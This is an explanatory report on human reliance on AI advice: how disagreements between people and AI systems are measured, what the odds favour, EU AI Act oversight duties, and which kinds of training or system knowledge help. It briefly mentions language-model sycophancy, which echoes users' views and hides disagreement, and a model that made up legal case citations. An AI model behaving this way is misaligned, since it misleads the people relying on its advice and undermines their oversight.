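# Does training people to understand AI systems improve how they handle disagreement with them?

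## What happens when a person and an AI system disagree?

Hospitals, schools and businesses use AI-assisted decision-making, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system gives advice and a person makes the decision. The system may be a classifier, which sorts each case into one of a few categories, or a large language model, which powers chatbots and answers in ordinary sentences. The person and the system often reach the same answer, so the advice affects the final decision mostly when they differ. If the person always gave way in those cases, or never did, one of the two would contribute nothing.

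Employers and legislators look to training for help with these disagreements, expecting that people who learn how AI systems work and where they fail will judge better when to follow them. Experiments can test whether this happens, but interpreting them requires defining exactly what a disagreement is and what counts as handling one well.

### The course of one decision

In a hypothetical case, a radiologist studies a chest scan and concludes that it shows no tumour. This is her first view, the judgement a person forms before seeing the AI system's advice. She then opens the system's output, which marks a small spot in the left lung as a probable tumour. Her first view and the advice differ, so the scan is a disagreement case.

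When an AI system marks a spot on a lung scan that a radiologist had not, she looks at the spot again. She checks whether anything in the image supports the marking and whether the system tends to raise false alarms on this sort of scan. She also considers how closely she examined that part of the lung and how often she misses spots of this size. She takes the consequences into account, since a missed tumour would harm the patient far more than an unnecessary second scan. Then she keeps her answer or changes it.

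Researchers use these same considerations to model such choices. The position paper *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws three influences on reliance from earlier work: how likely the person thinks the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right, and what is at stake. The first two are beliefs, so either can be mistaken. The radiologist's estimate of how likely she is to be right, her self-assessment, may be as far off as her estimate for the system.

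Psychologists used the judge-advisor framework to study advice between people long before they applied it to AI. In this framework, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. In the usual AI version, a participant answers a question, sees the system's answer and may then revise their own. If the answer is a number, the participant can also move part of the way toward the system's answer.

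In ordinary work, the AI's marking may already be on the screen when the radiologist opens the scan. She may then never form a first view, and nobody can say afterwards whether she would have disagreed. Large language models add a further difficulty because their answers can be partly right, so a user may have to accept one sentence and reject the next. Ibrahim and colleagues also point to sycophancy, the tendency of these models to produce answers that fit what the user already believes. A doctor who types her first view into a chatbot before asking for advice may get her own opinion back and miss a disagreement that would have alerted her.

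### Outcomes and their names

When a question has only two possible answers and a person's first answer differs from the AI system's advice, exactly one of them is right. The person can then keep a right answer, keep a wrong answer, switch to the right answer, or switch to the wrong answer.

| First view | Advice | What the person does | Outcome | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changes the answer | Rightly switching | Appropriate reliance |
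| Right | Wrong | Changes the answer | Wrongly switching | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the answer | Rightly staying | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the answer | Wrongly staying | Under-reliance |

Over-reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. When there are more than two possible answers, such as a choice among five diseases, the person's initial answer and the system's advice can differ and both be wrong. The person then has to find a third answer to be right.

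*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, uses a definition of appropriate reliance in which the person can tell right advice from wrong and acts on the difference. Reliance therefore has to be judged case by case. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, but by this definition that person is complying with the system, because they would accept the wrong answer just as readily.

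Over-reliance also covers more than wrongly switching. Suppose the radiologist and the system both overlook a tumour and she reports a clear scan. She has accepted wrong advice, although it didn't change her answer. Raees and Papangelis set out all eight combinations of a right or wrong first view, right or wrong advice and a right or wrong final answer. In half of them, the first view and the advice agree. The older way of counting, which they call the traditional view, includes those cases. A newer one, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes only cases of disagreement. Each approach appears in 10 of the 22 studies, and the other two use a third scheme.

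Whether a study records a person's answer before she sees the system's advice can change its result. Suppose the system is right on 90 of 100 scans, and a radiologist working alone reaches the same right answer on 74 of those 90. If she ignores the system, her final answers still match its right advice on 74 of the 90 scans, or 82%. A researcher who saw only those final answers could conclude that she had used the system well. Researchers need her initial answers to tell whether she accepted the advice or already agreed with it.

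Of the 22 studies, 20 had participants answer before they saw the advice, and four showed the advice together with the case (some did both). The share that asked for an answer first is probably much higher than in the field at large, because Raees and Papangelis included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, and many of those measures require an initial answer. Twenty of the 22 studies relied on lay users or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, so professionals like the radiologist in the example are rare in this literature.

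Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what a person did, while automation bias and algorithm aversion describe tendencies behind those errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. A radiologist who accepts the system's marking without looking at the spot shows automation bias even if the marking is right, but she over-relies only if it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore accurate recommendations or avoid the system altogether. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute such under-reliance to people overrating their own ability, remembering the system's past errors, not being able to see how it reaches its output, or having been uneasy with automation from the start.

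A person short of time may follow an AI system they distrust. For this reason, Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a feeling. They add that over-reliance is usually unintentional.

Parasuraman and Riley, whose typology of automation use Ibrahim and colleagues adopt, treated misuse (relying too much) and disuse (relying too little) as opposite failures. A course that focuses on AI errors could lead the radiologist to reject more false markings but also more correct ones. Whether her final answers improved would depend on how many of each she saw, and a study that measured only over-reliance would make the course look successful either way.

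### Four kinds of training

General instruction about AI aims to build AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can do and how to check them. The radiologist might learn that a system of this type picks up patterns from labelled examples and can do badly on scans unlike those examples. This knowledge applies to any system she uses, but it gives her little help when she must decide about one marked spot.

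A more specific approach is to teach people the weak points of one system. This is a form of onboarding, which means training on a particular system before starting to work with it. An instructor might tell a radiologist that the product often mistakes old surgical scars for tumours. Scans with such scars would be an error region, a describable group of cases in which a system is wrong unusually often. She can then check whether a scan belongs to that group. The method works only if somebody has found the error region and it is easy to recognise.

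A radiologist can learn about a system's errors by practicing on past scans. For each scan, she sees the system's advice, makes a decision, and then learns the correct answer. She may notice patterns that nobody has written down. But she will see few errors if the system is accurate. If it is wrong on one scan in twenty, a hundred practice scans will contain about five errors. The instructor can add more, but then the system will look worse in practice sessions than it is in actual use.

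Feedback on their own accuracy helps people compare themselves with the system. If the radiologist learns that she misses one small spot in five, she has a reason to take the marking seriously, and no lesson about the system could give her that reason. But a practice session that reveals the right answers teaches her about both the system's errors and her own, so it is hard to tell from an experiment that uses such sessions which lesson caused any improvement.

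All four differ from the explanations and warnings that an interface shows with each piece of advice, such as a highlighted region of the image, a confidence figure or a banner saying the system can make mistakes. People receive training before they see a case and can apply it to later ones, so a lesson on how to read the confidence figure would count as training. An experiment can distinguish the two by removing the explanation or warning and testing whether participants still decide better. Most of the interventions that Raees and Papangelis summarise are explanations, displays of uncertainty and other changes to how people receive or work through the advice, so their results do not establish what training can do.

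### What the EU AI Act requires

Mistakes of this kind have already had consequences outside the laboratory. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had made up. They note that skilled professionals are especially at risk when they lack time to check or have had little education about where systems go wrong. The lawyers relied too much on the model, but they probably didn't disagree with it, since they are unlikely to have had a prior view on whether the cases existed. The point about education is a reason to try training, but it does not yet show that training works.

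The European Union has nonetheless written training into law. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, such as a hospital that uses one. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of these duties and postponed others.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers AI systems in general. From 2 February 2025 it obliged providers and deployers to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. Since 27 July 2026 it has obliged them only to "take measures to support" its development, and they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every kind of organisation and weighed heavily on small ones.

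Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, but their requirements are much closer to the radiologist's problem. Article 14, in the version of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The Omnibus changed the dates from which both articles apply, but not their text. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to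 systems that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products under Annex I.

Medical devices fall under Annex I, so a high-risk scan reader like the one in the example would come under these articles in August 2028. Two provisions could weaken their effect. First, the Commission may limit how certain articles, including Article 14, apply where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. That power does not cover Article 26, so the hospital would still have to choose trained overseers. Second, the high-risk rules will generally not apply to systems already on the market before the starting date unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

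Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), writing before the Omnibus, find that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that authorities will struggle to enforce the duty to enable awareness of it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether human oversight is effective. It also notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules on human involvement. Even awareness is a modest target, because a radiologist can define automation bias and still accept a false marking.

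The Act specifies little about what the training should contain. Article 4 corresponds roughly to general instruction. Two other articles bear on the weak points of a particular system. Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that affect it, and Article 9 has providers offer deployers training "where appropriate" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). None of these articles mentions practice with a system's errors or feedback on the overseer's accuracy.

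## When should the person give way?

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override a system but does not specify when they should. For a yes-or-no decision, the answer is largely a matter of simple arithmetic and depends on how often the person is right, how often the system is right, and what the person can see in the particular case.

### The odds in a single disagreement

Suppose the radiologist is right on 70% of scans when she works alone, and the system is right on 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the system is just as likely to fail on the scans she misreads as on any others. Multiplying the percentages gives the share of scans in each group.

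| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 59.5% | 10.5% |
| Radiologist wrong | 25.5% | 4.5% |

The radiologist and the system disagree on 36% of scans (25.5% where the system is right and 10.5% where it is wrong). The system is therefore right in 71% of their disagreements, which is odds of 2.43 to 1. If the radiologist knows only that they disagree, she should give way.

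She usually knows more than that. For example, she may see an old surgical scar exactly where the system has marked a tumour. If such a scar is three times as likely to turn up when the marking is wrong as when it is right, the odds in favour of the system drop from 2.43:1 to 0.81:1, and she should keep her answer. If the scar is only twice as likely, the odds are still 1.21:1 in favour of the system, and she should give way. She should keep her answer only if her evidence against the advice is stronger than 2.43:1.

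That evidence has to be specific to the case. Her ordinary look at the scan doesn't count, because the 70% figure already includes it. She should keep her answer only when she is more than 85% likely to be right on this scan. Feeling unusually sure can justify keeping it, provided she is right more often when she feels that sure.

She needs much stronger evidence to overrule a more accurate system. If the system is right on 97% of scans, she is wrong and it is right on 29.1% of them, while the reverse happens on only 2.1%. She now needs evidence of about 13.9 to 1 in favour of her answer to keep it. At some point her judgement adds almost nothing. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment run in mid-2024 with GPT-4o, then a leading model. When GPT-4o was nearly certain, participants who saw its estimate were right less often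 than they would have been by simply following it. The experiment compared answers with and without the estimate and did not record first views, so it did not observe disagreement directly. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best division of labour would still leave a substantial share of statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI.

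Case-specific evidence can exist only if the system's errors follow some pattern. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which people can learn to recognise. If all of a system's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow whichever was more accurate on average, the person or the system, and training people to spot its errors would be pointless.

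### When the simple assumptions fail

People and systems often make errors on the same scans, because a blurred scan is hard for both. If the radiologist's accuracy stays at 70% and the system's at 85%, but both are wrong on 10% of scans instead of 4.5%, then only the system is right on 20% of scans and only the radiologist is right on 5%. They disagree less often, on 25% of scans, and the system is right in 80% of those cases. She therefore needs evidence favoring her own answer by 4 to 1 to stay with it. They also make the same mistake on more scans, where no disagreement alerts her to it.

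In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found signs that people and AI tend to make errors on the same cases. They used ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. For cases where one person and the AI disagreed, they checked how a second person, who had seen no advice, judged the same case. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, the two figures would be the same. The gap is stronger evidence of shared errors because the first person was right in every disagreement where the AI was wrong.

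The direction of the disagreement matters too. Suppose 20% of scans contain a tumour, and the radiologist and the system are each as accurate on those scans as on the rest. When the system marks a tumour that she did not see, it is right only 38% of the time. When she sees a tumour and the system does not, it is right 91% of the time. The 71% averages these two cases. If she also considers a missed tumour ten times as bad as a needless second scan, she should follow up any marking with more than a one in eleven chance of being right, even if it is probably wrong.

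Suppose instead that there are five possible diseases and that wrong answers are spread evenly over the four incorrect ones. When the system and the radiologist disagree, the system is right 65% of the time, the radiologist is right 27% of the time, and in the remaining cases neither is. The system's answer is still 2.43 times as likely to be right as hers, but she now also has a reason to consider a third. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time, compared with 93% when there are only two possible answers, because if they err independently they will seldom pick the same wrong disease.

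Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking whether an AI system can be a doctor's peer. In a passage from *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* that *The Deception of Certainty* quotes, Grote and Berens (2020) define peer disagreement as disagreement between two equally competent parties and ask how much weight a clinician should give the algorithm's diagnosis. On the "equal weight" view, peers should count each other's opinions equally, which matches the arithmetic, since the odds are 1 to 1 when both are equally accurate. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that an AI system can be a peer, however accurate it is, because they think it cannot give reasons for a diagnosis, revise it on hearing better ones, or bear responsibility for it, as a colleague can. They also argue that its track record is evidence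 about its advice in general and cannot settle a particular dispute. They propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor whom the system contradicts must consult a second physician. This makes it clearer who is responsible, but it gives no reason to ignore the track record, which is the source of the 2.43 to 1 odds. Berger and colleagues tested a very similar procedure on their ten datasets, letting a second person break the tie. Final answers were 4.45 percentage points more accurate than when one person received the AI's advice and decided alone.

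### Two measures of the response

A person can give way too rarely, too often, or in the wrong cases. Schemmer and colleagues use two measures to describe what people actually do.

The first measure, r, is the share of cases with a wrong first view and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance. The other measure, s, is the share of cases with a right first view and wrong advice in which she keeps her answer. They call it relative self-reliance.

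Cases where the person agreed with the system from the start are excluded because nobody can tell whether she relied on it or on herself. If she and the system were both wrong at first and she still arrives at the right answer, that is classified as collaboration instead of reliance.

For the radiologist and the 85% system, the two measures determine how often she ends up right:

final accuracy = 0.595 + 0.255r + 0.105s

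The 0.595 is the share of scans on which both were right from the start, assuming she never drops an answer the system confirms. If she always gives way, r is 1 and s is 0, and she is right on 85% of scans, the same as the system. If she never gives way, she is right on 70%. If she responded correctly to every disagreement, she would be right on 95.5%, because both were wrong on the remaining 4.5%.

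A change in r, the share of right corrections she accepts, affects her accuracy 2.43 times as much as an equal change in s, the share of wrong corrections she rejects, because her first view is wrong and the advice right more often than the reverse. This makes the system hard to beat. If she accepts 80% of the right corrections, she must reject at least 49% of the wrong ones to be as accurate as the system alone.

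In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues used these measures in an experiment with 199 online participants. Participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer, so the researchers could observe disagreement directly. Among those who saw only the advice, r was 29.6% and s was 71.9%. The researchers took the high s as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

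Participants switched almost as often when the advice was wrong (28.1% of cases, or an s of 71.9%) as when it was right (an r of 29.6%), and mostly kept their answers in both cases. A second group, which also saw which words had influenced the system, switched in 30.5% of cases when the advice was wrong (an s of 69.5%) and 38.9% when it was right. That gap is wider, but the rise in r was only just statistically significant. The researchers also chose the reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time, although the system was normally right on 86% of reviews, so the participants' final accuracy is a poor guide to ordinary use.

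### Threshold and discrimination

A high s can come from good judgement or from stubbornness. Berger and colleagues separate the two in responses to advice using signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for studying decisions under uncertainty.

We can think of each piece of conflicting advice as leaving the radiologist with an impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to look sounder than wrong advice, but some wrong advice looks sounder than some right advice. Discrimination is her ability to tell right advice from wrong. We measure it with d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance in standard deviations between her average impressions of right and wrong advice. Her threshold is how sound advice must look before she follows it, so a lower threshold means she accepts advice more readily in general. We can calculate both from r and s. For discrimination, d′ = z(r) − z(1 − s),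 where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. If she switches equally often for right and wrong advice, d′ is zero.

Suppose that before training her r is 0.80 and her s is 0.40. One course focuses on the system's mistakes and makes her more sceptical of all its advice. Another teaches her to recognise the scans on which the system fails.

| | r | s | d′ | Wrong advice accepted in disagreements | Final accuracy |
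|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 60% | 84.1% |
| After the course on mistakes | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 37% | 81.4% |
| After the course on recognising failures | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.37 | 30% | 87.3% |

Both courses sharply reduce over-reliance, but her accuracy falls by almost three points with one and rises by about three with the other. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a fall in over-reliance alone whether training worked, and also needs to know r, or at least final accuracy.

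The radiologist was too sceptical to begin with. At a d′ of 0.59, the best threshold would have her accept about 96% of right corrections and 89% of wrong ones. Her over-reliance would rise by almost half, but her accuracy would rise to 85.3%, barely above the system's. Without better discrimination she can add little, so it matters whether a course changes her discrimination or her threshold.

People can also raise their overall accuracy without getting better at telling right advice from wrong: if most advice is right, they only need to accept more of it. In the experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped participants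 tell the two apart. These results concern whether people accepted or rejected advice, not disagreement between the advice and a person's first view. An earlier experiment that did use r and s, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), found a similar but more harmful shift, in which explanations that included examples raised r and lowered s.

In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, from studies published between 2019 and 2024, people tended instead to keep their first view. They adopted the AI's advice in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their first view in 80% of those where that view was right. Those averages imply a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a strong reluctance to switch. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, while people ended up right in about 52%, so on average they would have done better by always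 giving way. In five of the ten datasets, the same people judged the same cases with and without advice.

People would have benefited from different changes on different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they could have improved a lot just by accepting more advice. On book reviews, where people reached 88% and the AI 84%, their threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral, and only getting much better at telling good advice from bad could have made a large difference. Berger and colleagues expected people who were weak at a task to accept more advice than people who were good at it, since they had more to gain, but found no systematic difference.

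### What the errors cost

Counting errors has a weakness, because some errors matter much more than others. If the radiologist and the system are about equally likely to be right on a scan, it hardly matters which judgment she follows. If the system is far more likely to be right, ignoring it is a serious mistake. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual case-by-case count treats both situations alike.

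Their alternative starts from the reliance level, the share of disagreement cases in which a person ends up with the AI's answer. They then compare the person's actual score with three others:

- The baseline is the score of the better of the two working alone.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the better bet.
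- The constrained benchmark is the score of that same ideal decision-maker when she must accept exactly as much advice as the real person did, but may choose where to accept it.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, or the performance lost by accepting too much or too little advice overall. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score, or the performance lost by accepting advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark so that they can compare experiments.

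Before training, the radiologist accepts the advice in 74% of disagreements, slightly more than the 71% in which it is right. An ideal decision-maker who always knows which answer is right would be right on 95.5% of scans, or on 94.3% if she had to accept the advice in 74% of disagreements. The radiologist is right on 84.1%. So only 1.2 points of her loss come from how much advice she accepts, and 10.2 come from accepting it in the wrong cases. This is consistent with the finding that she was too sceptical, because how much advice a person should accept depends on how well she can tell good advice from bad. The ideal decision-maker should accept 71% of the advice, while someone who can barely tell the difference should accept nearly all of it from a system this accurate.

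Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved the results, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely too much on the AI. People did accept more advice than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the AI is more likely to be right than they are. Participants appear not to have given their own answers before seeing the advice, so disagreement in that experiment is estimated from unaided answers rather than observed.

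The same method also identifies tasks on which people could hardly have improved on the AI. In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker would have scored only marginally higher than the AI alone. Training could have taught those participants to accept more advice, but they had almost no room to add anything of their own.

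### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. It measured differences using Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than people alone (g = 0.64). These averages don't show how often the combination won, and results varied widely between experiments. For decisions among fixed options, the combination's average shortfall against the better of the two was slightly larger (g = −0.27).

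The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, both outcomes occurred with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On bird photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

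Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The bird result supports this. People who chose between their own answer and the AI's without being able to tell which was right would score between 73% and 81%, so those who reached 90% must have been able to tell good advice from bad. But part of the overall pattern may simply reflect a general reluctance to switch answers, which Berger and colleagues found. This reluctance lowers accuracy a little when people are better than the AI and a lot when they are worse.

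A much larger update has since found a similar result. In *AutoAnalysis*, published on 26 October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse experiments that involved only generative AI, such as large language models. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of those results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI again did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The two analyses share almost no studies, so the problem persists with newer AI systems.

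The update has weaknesses that the earlier analysis does not. Its AI agents may have missed studies or misread statistics, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses compare final performance without examining disagreements, so they cannot show whether people lost accuracy by switching too rarely or in the wrong cases.

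## What must people know about the system to judge its advice?

To know when to follow an AI system, a person needs a way to tell its right advice from its wrong advice, and some kinds of knowledge about the system can provide one. A radiologist might know how the system works in general, how accurate it is overall, where it fails, what information it had, and what its stated confidence means. One training session could cover all of these, but they affect her judgment differently when she disagrees with the system.

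### Five things to know about one scan

The radiologist in the earlier example saw no tumour on a scan before the system marked a spot in the left lung. She is right on 70% of scans and the system on 85%, and their errors are independent. If we ignore which of them reported the tumour, the odds that the system is right are 2.43 to 1. The table shows how those odds change with what she learns. The figures are hypothetical.

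| What the radiologist learns | Odds that the system is right |
|---|---|
| How systems of this type work | 2.43 to 1 in every disagreement, as before |
| Its overall accuracy is 97%, not 85% | 13.9 to 1 in every disagreement |
| It often fails on scans with surgical scars | 0.81 to 1 with a scar, 4.86 to 1 without |
| It had no access to an older scan, which shows the same spot unchanged | 0.24 to 1 |
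| Its confidence figures are reliable | 0.64 to 1 at 60% confidence, 8.1 to 1 at 95% |

A radiologist cannot learn from a general lesson about AI whether the system is likely to fail on a particular scan. The lesson may make her warier, but equally so of every marking the system makes. It therefore changes how readily she accepts advice (her threshold) but not how well she tells right advice from wrong (her discrimination).

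Learning the system's overall accuracy also mostly changes her threshold for accepting its advice. She needs the figure, because someone who believes that a 97% accurate system is right 85% of the time will reject too much good advice. But learning it raises her estimate of the odds that the system is right equally in every disagreement, so it gives her no reason to trust one marking more than another.

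Surgical scars are different because only some scans show them. In the table's hypothetical case, scars appear in 60% of the disagreements in which the system is wrong and in 20% of those in which it is right. If she keeps her answer whenever she sees a scar and otherwise accepts the system's, she rejects 60% of the wrong corrections and accepts 80% of the right ones. She is then right on 86.2% of scans, compared with 85% if she always accepted the system's answer. The gain is small because scars are an imperfect sign of error, so she also rejects a fifth of the right corrections.

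The older scan is private information, meaning relevant information that the person has and the system does not. A spot that has not changed in five years is unlikely to be a tumour. The table is based on the assumption that such a finding is ten times as likely when the marking is wrong as when it is right. The radiologist can count it in full only because the system processed today's image alone. If the system had compared the two scans, its marking would already reflect the older one, and she would be counting the same evidence twice. So she has to know what information the advice was based on before she can tell how much her own adds.

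A confidence figure helps if it is calibrated, meaning that markings with a stated confidence of 60% are right 60% of the time. The radiologist, who is right 70% of the time, should then keep her answer when the figure is below 70% and give way when it is above. But if markings labelled 90% are right only 65% of the time, the label implies odds of 3.9 to 1 in the system's favour when the true odds are 0.80 to 1, so she would give way when she should not.

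### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians want to know more about a system than its accuracy. For *Hello AI*, Cai and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons behind individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know in advance the system's strengths and limitations, the medical standards it reflected, and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared this to knowing a colleague well enough to interpret their second opinion.

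The design goal can matter a great deal in a disagreement. If the designers tuned a system to miss almost no cancers, it will raise many false alarms. A mark from the system is therefore weak evidence of cancer, but if it marks nothing, that is strong evidence that there is none. A pathologist who knows this can respond differently depending on whether only the system or only the pathologist found cancer.

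*Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (Lee, Choo and Thilarajah, 2024) reports interviews with 12 health professionals and four students about a system for assessing stroke patients in rehabilitation. Besides the usual performance figures, participants asked for benchmarks to compare those figures with, an account of the system's practical benefits, and a chance to try it out. Both studies are small and record what people wanted. Neither tested whether people who received this information handled disagreements better, and people can ask for information that doesn't help them.

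### Knowing why and how often a system errs

Explaining a system's errors can make people trust it too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. At first the students considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they were told why the aid might err. Students who were told this trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

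This looks like a change in the threshold for accepting advice. Knowing why an aid errs can make its errors seem excusable without making them easier to spot. A radiologist who is told that the system confuses scars with tumours, but who cannot recognise the scars herself, may forgive its mistakes and go on accepting them. However, the results concern students' trust and reliance in general, not how they resolved individual disagreements.

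*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) did record first views, and tested what happens when people learn how often a system is right. Its 545 online participants each read five transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and picked the one they thought was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript, which they could adopt in place of their own. The guesses came from GPT-4, and the researchers selected them so that one, two or three of the five were right. Half the participants learned how many were right before deciding whether to adopt the AI's guesses.

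| AI accuracy | Participants' first accuracy | Switched, AI accuracy undisclosed | Switched, AI accuracy disclosed | Final accuracy, undisclosed | Final accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% | 38% | 44% |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% | 48% | 46% |

The switching rates are shares of all transcripts, including those on which the participant and the AI already agreed. When participants weren't told the AI's accuracy, they switched about equally often whichever AI they had, and on average they expected it to be right on three of the five transcripts. Telling them its accuracy made them switch less when the AI was less accurate than they expected, but made little difference when it was as accurate as they expected.

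Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that telling people how accurate an AI is protects them from a poor one. When the AI was 20% accurate, participants who did not know this ended up five percentage points less accurate than they started, while the accuracy of those who knew did not fall. But the uninformed group had started at about 31% and the informed group at about 25%, so the two ended up almost equally accurate, which is weak evidence of a benefit. Disclosure significantly raised final accuracy only when the AI was 40% accurate.

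Participants also made poor use of the AI's accuracy figure when the AI was more accurate than they were. Those who knew that the AI was right on 60% of transcripts could have matched that by always adopting its guess, but they reached only 46%. On average they thought their own first guess had about a 60% chance of being right, when the true figure was 37%, so they compared an accurate figure for the AI with an inflated one for themselves. The AI's figure was also unusually precise, because it described the same five transcripts they were judging. A hospital can offer only a system's record on past patients, who may differ from the next one.

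### Information the system lacks

Private information gives people the clearest reason to depart from advice, but they often use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) gave online participants an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. They suspected that people use "naïve advice weighting", mixing their own forecast with the algorithm's in the same proportion every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

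Suppose a shopkeeper always settles halfway between her own sales forecast and an algorithm's. On an ordinary Saturday, the algorithm correctly predicts 100 sales, she predicts 120, and she settles on 110. The next Saturday there is a street festival, which the algorithm has no data about. It predicts 100 again, she correctly predicts 160, and she settles on 130. She followed the algorithm too little on the first Saturday and too much on the second, and no fixed weighting of the two forecasts would have been right on both days.

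The experiment confirmed the bias, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they could not see how it combined those inputs. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%.

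These experiments are good evidence that knowing a system's inputs can help people decide when to depart from its advice and by how much. However, the experiments measured errors in numerical forecasts, not whether people kept or changed an answer in a disagreement.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), an earlier theoretical paper, supports the same approach. It considers a company that feeds a forecaster's answer into an algorithm. The company can ask for her complete forecast, or ask only how far the algorithm should adjust its prediction for information it does not use. When people's judgements contain random error, the second question leads to more accurate predictions, probably because someone who produces a whole forecast can make mistakes about all of it, including the parts the algorithm already handles well. For the radiologist, this means starting from the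 system's answer and asking what she knows that the system had no access to.

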